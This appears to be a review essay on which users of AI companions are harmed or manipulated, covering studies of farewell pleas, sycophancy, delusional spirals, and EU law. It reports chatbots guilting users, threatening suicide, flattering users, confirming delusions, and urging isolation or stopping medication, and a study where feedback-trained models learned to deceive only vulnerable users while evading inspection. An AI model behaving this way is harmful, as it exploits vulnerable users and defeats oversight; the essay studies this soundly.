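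Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) offer a way to judge the reply in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. They say that a companion harms someone if she ends up worse off overall than she would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is realistic here because Flourish let people leave without trying to keep them. Knox and colleagues count lost time and reduced control over one's own life among the possible harms, but they limit their analysis to substantial harm, and three hours a year would be hard to call substantial.

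The loss of control is a better objection to these tactics than the loss of time. The user has decided to leave, and a message changes what she does without giving her a good reason to stay. Participants stayed for reasons other than expected enjoyment, so the company can't easily say that it gave them more of what they wanted. But they lost only a little control, since most of those who replied also repeated that they were leaving.

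The reply is right about what the experiment can prove, because people who give in on something small may still refuse something that matters. Singer's young man, for example, took off his shoes at the lecture but declined to come back. Although the farewell experiments are good evidence that ordinary adults respond to manipulative messages, they give little reason to think the same adults would hand over their savings or cut off a friend.

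### Sixteen young adults and their companions

People in long relationships with chatbots have more to lose. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat history. Some used companion apps such as Replika, and others used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

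The most common tactic was mild. Companions kept ending their messages with a question, so the conversation never reached a natural stopping point. Other messages asked the user for care. When one participant told his companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was causing the concern. Another participant said good morning to her companion and then had to swear repeatedly that she really loved him.

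Sometimes the drama cost money. One woman's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day, so she then had to pay. The defence that a few minutes don't matter is much weaker when the extra conversation leads directly to a charge.

In the worst case, a woman wanted to leave a companion that insulted her and objected to her clothes. It replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it wasn't a real person, but the message frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill man in a book the woman hadn't read. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are designed to hold on to their users, but in this case the behaviour may have come from the character rather than a decision by the company.

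These accounts fit De Freitas's prediction better than the experiment does. The pleas kept strangers chatting for well under a minute, while people attached to their companions answered with long reassurances. But these users may have been unusually responsive before they opened the app, and there was no comparison group of people who had tried a companion and found it dull.

A sample of 16 people can establish that a tactic exists and show in detail how it feels to users, but not how common it is. One suicide threat among 16 randomly sampled users would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 30%, and these users weren't randomly sampled. Chen and Hiniker advertised on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached people who had posted about their relationships, and the participants chose which messages to share. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) appears to describe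 the same 16 people, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Six of the 16 relationships had ended, including the one with the suicide threat, so leaving was possible even under the harshest of these tactics.

### Flattery and personality

Companions also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common it is in 11 leading models. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said in 51% of cases that the poster was not at fault.

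The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an AI's verdict on it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

On a seven-point scale, people who used the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who used the disapproving one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change. The differences were larger for the imagined quarrels, at about 2 points and 1.5 points. Some people called the approving AI objective, and in both experiments people trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

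Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible. They recorded each participant's age, gender, attitude to AI and answers to a ten-question personality test. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the approving AI's effect on people's judgements, and none of them significantly changed how much more people trusted or liked that AI.

This is the most direct test so far of whether personality matters, but it is weaker than it sounds. In a randomised experiment, adjusting for personality should hardly change the average effect, even if some people respond far more than others. The researchers would need to test whether the effect differs between kinds of people, which takes a much larger sample. Judging by the published margin of error, the real-quarrel experiment could quite easily have missed a trait that made the effect nearly twice as large in half the participants as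 in the rest. The researchers also used no tests of suggestibility or gullibility, which should be better than a short general questionnaire at identifying people who are easily led.

Another problem is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot. One version approved and the other condemned, so the gap between them might come from flattery, criticism or both. The result would look the same if the flattery did nothing and the criticism lowered people's opinion of themselves by a point. The experiments do show that people from a broad sample shift their view of their own quarrels after a short talk with a machine, but not how much of that shift is due to manipulation.

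The version Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* brings the total to three experiments and 2,405 participants. They again report that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship.

### Could a perfectly rational user be misled?

Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, argue that flattery can mislead even people who reason well. They built a mathematical model of a user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and simulated her conversations with a sycophantic chatbot. This user was still at risk of a delusional spiral, in which she grows increasingly confident of something false. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the risk but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still select facts that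 confirmed what she already thought.

A simplified example, not taken from the paper, shows how true facts can do this. Suppose Anna and Beth each wonder whether their colleagues are plotting to have them sacked. Anna thinks there is a 40% chance and Beth a 60% chance. Some facts about the office point towards a plot and are 1.5 times as likely to turn up if there is one. Others point the other way and are 1.5 times as likely to turn up if there isn't. A rational person who hears a fact multiplies or divides her odds accordingly:

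new odds of a plot = old odds × 1.5 for a fact in favour, or ÷ 1.5 for a fact against

Anna and Beth each tell a chatbot what they suspect, and it replies with ten true facts that support the suspicion. Beth's odds of a plot rise from 1.5 to about 86, so she is now 99% sure there is one. Anna's fall from 0.67 to about 0.01, so she is 99% sure there isn't. They reach opposite conclusions even though nobody has lied to them and neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

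The example assumes that both people treat the chatbot's ten facts as a fair sample. If Beth knew that the chatbot would find ten facts in her favour whether or not a plot existed, she would learn nothing from them and stay at 60%. Her reasoning is sound, but she is wrong about her source. The American Moonies who didn't realise which church they were joining were in a similar position.

A simulation can prove that someone can be led astray without reasoning poorly, but it can't show how many real users are led astray. Real users may be safer than the simulated ideal reasoner because they get bored, forget what the chatbot wrote or ask a friend. They may also be less safe because they like being right.

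### Models that learn whom to manipulate

An app might send the messages discussed so far to anyone, but language models can also learn to target susceptible users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models by rewarding replies that earned the equivalent of a thumbs-up from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest.

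A hypothetical example shows why training might produce this. Suppose users give honest help an average score of 0.80. Suppose also that the vulnerable 2% give manipulation a score of 1.00, while everyone else resents it and gives it only 0.10.

| How the model behaves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.800 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.118 |
| Manipulates only the vulnerable 2% | 0.804 |

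The gain from targeting is tiny, but training favours whatever scores higher, provided that the model can tell from the conversation who is vulnerable.

Such a model would be hard to detect. An inspector who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. An experiment on a general sample, like the one with Jessie, might find almost no average effect, so the model could pass as safe. Good results with ordinary users are therefore weak evidence that a model trained in this way is safe.

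Williams and Carroll decided in advance that 2% of their simulated users would be vulnerable, so their result doesn't show that real people fall into two distinct groups. Cheng and colleagues later found that real people gave higher ratings to an AI that took their side, even when other people thought they were in the wrong. A company that trains a model on its users' ratings could therefore reward flattery without meaning to. That finding is about flattery in general, so it doesn't show that any commercial model singles out vulnerable users.

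A model that did so would not need information about whether a weakness was lasting. It would respond to what the user wrote that day, and people write about a bad month as well as lifelong difficulties. It might manipulate Beth in the autumn after her father's death and give her ordinary answers two years later.

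## Which users of AI companions come to harm?

Serious harm is hard to study in experiments because it is rare. If one user in a thousand came to serious harm, a trial with a thousand participants would probably include one such person or none, which is too few to show who is at risk. Researchers have therefore also studied real conversations, which companies hold in the millions, and reports of people who became deluded or suicidal while using a chatbot. These sources contain far more cases but much less information about what the users were like beforehand.

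### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model rated and summarised the conversations so the researchers did not have to read them. In a test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard because the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe).

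The researchers used the model to check whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their values, or lead them to act against those values. They call these potential distortions because a transcript seldom records what the user did next. They also had the model rate four "amplifying factors" that they expected to make harm more likely.

| What the model looked for | What counted as severe | Share of conversations |
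|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or danger and can't judge things well | 1 in 300 |
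| Attachment | The user's sense of who they are depends on the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | The user can't get through the day without the chatbot | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the chatbot as a master or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

Vulnerability here means distressing circumstances, such as a mental health crisis, a major life change or social isolation. Most of the vulnerable users had partial support, such as a therapist from whom they hid their symptoms. Of the rest, more had solid support than had none.

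The more vulnerable the user, the more often the conversation had at least a moderate potential to mislead, and the same was broadly true of the other three factors. But most severely vulnerable users did not meet the worst kind of reply. Even if every case of severe reality distortion had involved a severely vulnerable user, it would have affected only about a quarter of such users' conversations:

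0.076% ÷ 0.30% ≈ 25%

The link between vulnerability and distortion may also come partly from how the model rated the conversations. If a user writes that her neighbours are tracking her and Claude agrees, the model can count the same messages as evidence of both a crisis and distortion.

In some conversations, users revealed that harm had probably already happened. About 720 conversations (0.048% of the total) contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 270 (0.018%) contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. Users in the second group had typically sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and regretted it afterwards.

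Attachment and authority projection had the strongest associations with these signs of actual harm, ahead of vulnerability. How a user relates to the chatbot may matter more than what is going wrong in her life. But these users may also just have disclosed more harm. The researchers could detect harm only if the user told Claude about it, and someone who treats Claude as a husband or a master probably tells it more than someone who asks for advice once and leaves.

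The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so their study can't show whether vulnerability is a lasting trait or a temporary state. Someone in the first crisis of her life and someone who has been in crisis for ten years might write the same message. The study's definition of vulnerability also gives more weight to temporary troubles. Beth would probably have counted as vulnerable in the autumn after her father's death, whereas a contented man who believes whatever he reads would not. The researchers would record any harm to him as harm to someone who wasn't vulnerable. Following the same accounts for a year would help, and in its summary of the research Anthropic suggests studying users over time as well as single exchanges.

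Anthropic also writes that the users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for these answers and usually accept them. That is fair for the drafted messages, which the users had requested, but less convincing for the false beliefs. Someone who asks whether she is imagining a conspiracy wants to know the truth, so a groundless "CONFIRMED" deceives her even though she asked.

Users' ratings are a poor guide to who has come to harm. Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate, and found that approval was below average where people seemed to have acted against their own values but above average where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss people who had come to believe, for example, that their family was plotting against them.

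### Character.AI users with few friends

People use Claude mostly for work, and about 40% of the conversations were about software. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, is closer to what most people mean by a companion. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories according to the preprint, or 244 according to Stanford's later account of the published study.

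Only 11.8% said that companionship was their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51% described their favourite one with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to name companionship as their main reason, and they told the chatbots more about themselves. But the size of a person's network, together with age, gender, relationship status and length of use, explained only about 3% of the variation in who gave that reason, so these facts are a poor guide to who is seeking companionship.

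Users who came for companionship had lower well-being than other users, and the gap was wider among those who used the chatbots heavily or confided in them more. Chatbots may harm the people who rely on them most, or unhappy people may be more likely to seek company from chatbots and use them heavily. The survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Three of its six well-being questions were about loneliness, social support and belonging, so people who turned to a chatbot because they had few friends would tend to score badly on them whatever effect the chatbot had.

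In a preprint by Zhang and colleagues, heavier use of AI companions went with higher well-being across all users, and the association was stronger among people with fewer friends. Zhang and colleagues describe the same result from the other direction, as a sign that friends make less difference to the well-being of heavy users. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that heavy use went with poor well-being among people with small networks, but the preprint's figures don't show this.

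They also found no evidence that using chatbots for companionship was worse for people with small social networks than for people with large ones. They consider any difference negligible, but their estimate is imprecise. For people with few friends, the association with lower well-being could be more than twice as strong as for the average user, or it could be almost absent.

Users can have low well-being without a chatbot having harmed them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm in the conversations themselves. It examined 114 conversations, none of them purely role-play, that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. In 63%, the user showed a sign of relying too much on the companion, such as trouble disengaging or letting it make important judgements. Only 12 (10.5%) contained visible harm, such as withdrawal from other people.

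At least 60 of the 72 conversations with signs of overreliance therefore contained no visible harm. Overreliance is a poor predictor of who will be harmed, at least when judged from one conversation. But some harm never appears in a chat, and people who have had a terrible experience with a companion may not want to donate their chats.

### What the randomised trials add

Random assignment avoids the question of why people sought out a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

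Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. Participants chose how long to talk, so this doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes, though reports of the trial often treat it as the cause. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps but can't account for events during the month. For example, a man whose girlfriend left him in the second week might both chat more and finish the month lonelier.

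The conditions that the researchers did randomise had small, mixed effects. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among the people who seemed most at risk, those already highly dependent after the first week, the more expressive, human-sounding voice led to less dependence by the end than text did.

Fang and colleagues also looked for lasting characteristics that went with worse results. People who readily formed attachments or avoided their own emotions tended to end the month lonelier. Older participants and those who had used companion apps before became more dependent. This is some of the better evidence that traits matter, because the researchers measured them at the start. But they tested many characteristics without predicting which would matter, so some of the results may be due to chance. The trial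 also had no group without a chatbot, so people who avoid their emotions might have become lonelier during those weeks anyway.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they reported on their relationships. Four weeks later, 62% of the word-game players had kept playing for at least a while after the trial, but only 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting.

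They then tested directly whether a vulnerable few were more affected. They sorted the Replika users into 31 vulnerable people and 47 others, based on loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, mental health conditions and social health. The vulnerable group did not report a larger effect on their social lives. But with so few people, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. It also measured the size of the reported effect, whether good or bad, so it was not specifically a test of harm.

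Wanting social contact in the moment, which is closer to a temporary state, did make a difference. On the first day, participants rated how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now". Those who wanted it more came to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of .40), while general loneliness was not associated with seeing it that way (.03). People who saw Replika as more humanlike in turn reported a larger effect on their relationships. The day-one answers still predicted how people saw Replika on day 21, even though the wording suggests a passing mood. Either a first impression lasted or some people nearly always want company.

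The largest trial shows that attachment doesn't depend only on the user. In *Neural steering vectors*, the paper that also describes participants' goodbyes to their AI, Hannah Rose Kirk and her colleagues recruited 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population, to talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned each person to one.

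People who used the warmer versions felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and 10 points more understood. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model, and the warmest model put some people off. The warmer versions were at first 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session that gap had shrunk to 4 points, while sadness when conversations ended had grown.

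In the Claude study, attachment was one of the two factors most strongly associated with signs of harm. That association may not identify a susceptible type of person, because Kirk and colleagues increased attachment in a cross-section of British adults by changing the model. The effects were modest, and the trial did not measure delusions or ruined relationships. Even so, a company that makes its model warmer may cause more of its existing users to become attached.

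### Who feels less lonely

AI companions seem to make people feel better for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who talked to a chatbot each day for a week were less lonely after the sessions than before them, and they had underestimated how much it would help. Loneliness also declined gradually in a comparison group without the chatbot, perhaps because people found the study's daily check-ins caring, so some of the improvement over the week may have come from taking part in the study.

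Longer trials have found little lasting relief. Over three weeks, Replika reduced loneliness no more than word games did, and four weeks with Kirk's models had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health. Loneliness fell slightly in Fang's trial, but the trial had no chatbot-free group, so the change could have been seasonal. A companion may relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over the following month, which resembles the relief effect that Marc Galanter saw in religious groups.

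The benefits also seem to depend on how people regard the chatbot. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt more cared for, but the groups differed only slightly in general loneliness. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who found Replika more humanlike were more likely to report that it had helped their relationships, although a separate measure of their social health showed no such pattern. So the users who seem most open to a companion's influence also report the most benefit from it.

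Nguyen and colleagues note that some users credit a companion with easing suicidal thoughts. If those users are right, even a rare benefit of this kind could outweigh a great deal of wasted time. It would also go to people in crisis, who would count as severely vulnerable in the Claude study.

### Delusions in people with and without a history of illness

Journalists use "AI psychosis" for cases in which someone becomes deluded during long conversations with a chatbot. Doctors don't recognise it as a diagnosis. Most of the cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that often accompany psychosis, so *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses the term "AI delusions" instead. People in these cases often believe that the chatbot is conscious, that it has a divine message for them, or that they have uncovered a conspiracy.

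In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimated that 0.15%, or 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that the first figure doesn't separate delusions linked to the chatbot from psychosis in general. A man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years could be counted whether ChatGPT made him worse, helped him or had no effect.

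A weekly figure also leaves open whether these people are a lasting group. If the same 560,000 users showed signs every week, they would be 0.07% of users, and a company could in principle learn who they are. If different users did so each week, the total over a year would be much larger:

52 × 0.07% ≈ 3.6% of users, or about 29 million people

Susceptibility must be partly a lasting trait and partly a temporary state. OpenAI could find out how much each contributes by checking how many of the users counted in one week's estimate are counted again a month later. This would distinguish trait from state better than any number of separate weekly estimates.

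The main dispute is whether chatbots produce delusions only in people who were already ill. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) reports that many of the known cases had existing mental health conditions, and warns that it is hard to infer causes from them. It cites 17 possible cases from the media, none of which clinicians had confirmed. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists an adult with bipolar disorder who developed "New Age" delusions after heavy use and went to hospital with psychosis. It also lists the man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II, encouraged by a Replika companion called Sarai. The judge found he had been psychotic.

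But the same table lists someone who was emotionally fragile after a break-up and had no reported history of mental illness, and an autistic person with no earlier psychiatric incidents. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He was evidently already using ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of reality.

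If these histories are accurate, the claim that only people with a known illness are affected is false. But the histories don't establish that the chatbot was the cause, because anyone who develops a psychotic illness has no history of psychosis before the first episode. Suppose one person in 5,000 has a first episode each year. Among 800 million users, that would be 160,000 people a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would probably talk to a chatbot about their new beliefs. The Human Line Project, which collects reports of delusions linked to chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases when Torres's story appeared in that paper. With so few cases, we can't tell whether chatbots have raised the total number of first episodes.

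One possible explanation is that people like Torres had a hidden weakness. *The Psychogenic Machine* proposes that many cases begin with "latent vulnerability" during an ordinary task, which is plausible and fits the diathesis–stress model. But if the only evidence of the weakness is that the person later became deluded, no case could count against the theory. A useful version would name something doctors could check beforehand, such as a family history of psychosis.

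The sources of the cases also bias the evidence in opposite directions. Psychiatrists mostly see people who are ill enough to need treatment, many of whom have been ill before. Journalists find a better story in an accountant who loses touch with reality for the first time while using a chatbot than in a patient who relapses. Cult researchers had the same problem when they compared clinicians' and sociologists' reports on converts.

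The chatbot's behaviour matters in either case, because a user's illness may explain why she first writes that the radio is sending her messages but not why the chatbot agrees. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on conversations from 18 people who said they had been through a delusional spiral. The chatbots still behaved in ways associated with such spirals.

### Isolation and lost sleep in the case reports

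Isolation appears often in these stories, but sometimes it results from the conversations with the chatbot. Torres left his family after the chatbot advised him to. In *Lost in Delusion*, a chatbot encouraged the adult with bipolar disorder to cut off people who were trying to help. Another told a young man to stop taking his prescribed medication and described his parents as dangerous, according to his mother. Someone who interviewed these users afterwards might mistake their isolation for what made them vulnerable in the first place. The groups that separated Amy and other members from their families isolated them in much the same way.

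There is far less evidence on sleep. One clinical report in *Lost in Delusion* describes a 41-year-old man who became paranoid and grandiose after long use of AI at work and very little sleep. He had also been taking anabolic steroids or other hormones, and had had an earlier psychosis after using steroids and cannabis. Sleeplessness could have made him easier to mislead, as it seems to have done for students in the laboratory, but it is also a common early sign of mania. One case with so many possible causes can't show whether sleeplessness contributed to his illness or was an early symptom of it.

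None of these cases shows whether talking to a chatbot late at night adds to the risk. Companies record when each message arrives, so they could study this without users' medical histories. They could compare the same person's conversations at three in the morning and three in the afternoon, so that lasting differences between users would cancel out. People may save their worst troubles for the night, so the comparison would also have to match conversations by subject.

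## Should protection cover everyone or only vulnerable users?

Lawmakers have to decide whom to protect from manipulative chatbots before researchers can tell them which users will come to harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of "evidence dilemma" across AI policy. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people open to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

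Whether protection should cover everyone depends partly on who is susceptible. If manipulation works mainly on a small group with a lasting weakness, the law can protect only that group. If it works on almost anyone after a bad month, a law that lists vulnerable groups will miss many of the people who need protection.

### Protecting a group, banning a tactic or responding to a state

Suppose a companion app responds to every goodbye with a plea to stay. The law could ban these pleas only for identified groups, such as children, or for everyone. It could also require the app to detect when a user is distressed and stop the pleas until the user recovers.

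Protecting only vulnerable users puts the effort where the risk is greatest and leaves other adults free to choose. A court can establish a birth date or a diagnosis more easily than a mood. Strict rules, such as a ban on romantic role-play, are easier to justify if they apply only to ten-year-olds. Special protection may weaken if too many people qualify for it. A post on the legal blog Transformative Private Law warns that the word "vulnerable" becomes less precise if everyone is potentially vulnerable.

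A ban on the tactic works even if the company knows nothing about the user. Nobody has to prove that the user was weak, and a woman whose husband has just died has the same protection as she had before his death. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues for this kind of protection on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights. She points out that money trouble, exhaustion, distress or loneliness may change how someone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer such weaknesses from behaviour. Ordinary adults also respond to some of these tactics, as the experiment with Jessie showed.

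Detection is most attractive for chatbot behaviour that is harmless to most people but dangerous to a few. A character who sends coded messages from another galaxy may be fun for a science fiction fan but disastrous for someone who is becoming psychotic. Banning such characters would take them away from the fan, and protecting only people with a diagnosis would miss anyone having a first episode. A chatbot that tracks the conversation might detect the change before a doctor does.

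### A million users

The risks in the following example are invented. An app has a million users, 5% of whom are vulnerable. Over a year, 2% of the vulnerable users come to harm, compared with 0.2% of the others.

| | Vulnerable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Risk of harm | 2% | 0.2% |
| People who come to harm | 1,000 | 1,900 |

A vulnerable user is ten times as likely to come to harm, yet nearly two-thirds of the people harmed are not vulnerable, because there are so many more of them. The vulnerable become the majority only if

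risk ratio > 95% ÷ 5% = 19

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made this point about disease in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). In one of his examples, the risk of Down's syndrome rises steeply with the mother's age, but mothers under 30 had about half of the affected babies because they had most of the babies. This leads to what Rose called the prevention paradox, in which a measure that does a great deal of good across a population may offer very little to each person who takes part.

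In the example, a perfect shield for the vulnerable group would prevent 1,000 cases of harm. A rule that covered everyone and reduced each person's risk by only 35% would prevent slightly more:

2,900 × 0.35 = 1,015

But the shield applies to 50 people for each case it prevents, and the general rule applies to nearly 1,000, who would all lose whatever the rule took away. That would be a strong objection to banning something users value, such as companions that remember them, but a weak one to banning pleas that interrupt a goodbye, since few people would miss the pleas.

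Counting cases also treats every harm as equal. If harm to a vulnerable user is on average twice as serious, the harm to the 1,000 vulnerable people outweighs the harm to the 1,900 others. The result depends just as much on how broadly one defines vulnerability. If only one user in 300 counts as vulnerable, which is the share of Claude conversations that showed severe vulnerability, vulnerable users would have to be more than 299 times as likely to be harmed as other users to make up most of those harmed. If half of all users count, any extra risk makes them the majority of those harmed.

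### Vulnerable in January, fine by June

So far the example has treated the vulnerable 5% as fixed. Suppose instead that 5% of users are vulnerable in any month, and that each month's group is a fresh draw from all users. The share who are vulnerable at some point in a year would be:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

A company that listed its vulnerable users in January would then find only one in twenty of June's vulnerable users on its list. Almost half of users would need protection at some time, although only 5% would need it on any given day.

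Real turnover must be lower than a complete change every month. Grief, debt and illness usually last longer than that, so many users who were vulnerable in January would still be vulnerable in February. Some people also have one crisis after another. If the group changed completely every three months, about 19% of users would be vulnerable at some point in the year, and if it never changed, the share would stay at 5%. Until companies follow the same accounts over time, nobody will know how quickly a list of vulnerable users would go out of date.

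### The European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, contains both a general ban and a ban that protects particular groups. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques on anyone, if these impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", again if significant harm is likely. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

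A newly bereaved adult probably can't rely on the second ban. The February 2025 version of the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* excludes "grievances or loneliness" because any person may experience them. "Grievances" may be a mistake for "grief", but grief would fall outside the ban by the same reasoning. The ban may cover temporary unemployment and heavy debt, even though they pass. So a chatbot might break the rule by exploiting a widow's debts, but not by exploiting her grief.

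The Commission adds that the first ban may cover the exploitation of loneliness. The ban can also apply to techniques that people notice but can't resist, and to manipulation that a model learned in training without anyone intending it. One of the Commission's examples is a service that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour.

But the widow would have to prove more under the general ban than under the one for listed groups. She would have to show that the technique had appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision, which the Commission doesn't require of children or disabled people because it considers that ability already limited by their vulnerability. She would also have to show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely, and an extra minute and a half of chatting wouldn't meet that standard. And a company isn't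 responsible for harm caused by events in a user's life that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen. That could be a good defence if she never mentioned her husband's death, but a poor one if she talked about it every night.

According to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission considers companion systems designed to be engaging unlikely to cause significant harm if they involve no manipulative or deceptive practices.

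EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so it can cover smaller wrongs. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts normally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, whom Goanta, a law professor at Utrecht University, describes as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a practice affects a particularly vulnerable group, a court can judge it by its effect on that group instead. The directive lists mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability. Credulity is close to what the gullibility questionnaires measure, and the list as a whole fits the trait view. But under a separate rule on aggressive selling, it matters whether a trader knowingly exploited a customer's misfortune, which could include a death in the family.

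On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new test of vulnerability would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. A recent bereavement would be a natural example, but companies could still dispute whether grief had impaired a particular customer's judgment. They could cite Joseph Forgas's experiments, in which sad people were harder to fool.

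The proposal would also ban manipulative online interfaces for all users. It lists ten forbidden design practices, including repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. It would count continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so a company could no longer argue that, because nobody bought anything, consumer law doesn't apply to a chatbot's response when a user says goodbye. A court would still have to decide whether a chatbot's reply is part of an interface. The Commission estimates that the proposed measures would prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of people's time, which adds up across a continent even if each person loses only three hours.

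The proposal is weaker on addictive features, which include endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI, because companies would mostly just have to let users turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. She expects irritating settings, like cookie banners, that companies later blame on Brussels.

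The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take a position on the Digital Fairness Act or the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026 to protect children. Under the KIDS Act, AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Adults might benefit if companies redesigned these chatbots for everyone, but the law itself would not protect them.

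### The United States, China and Britain

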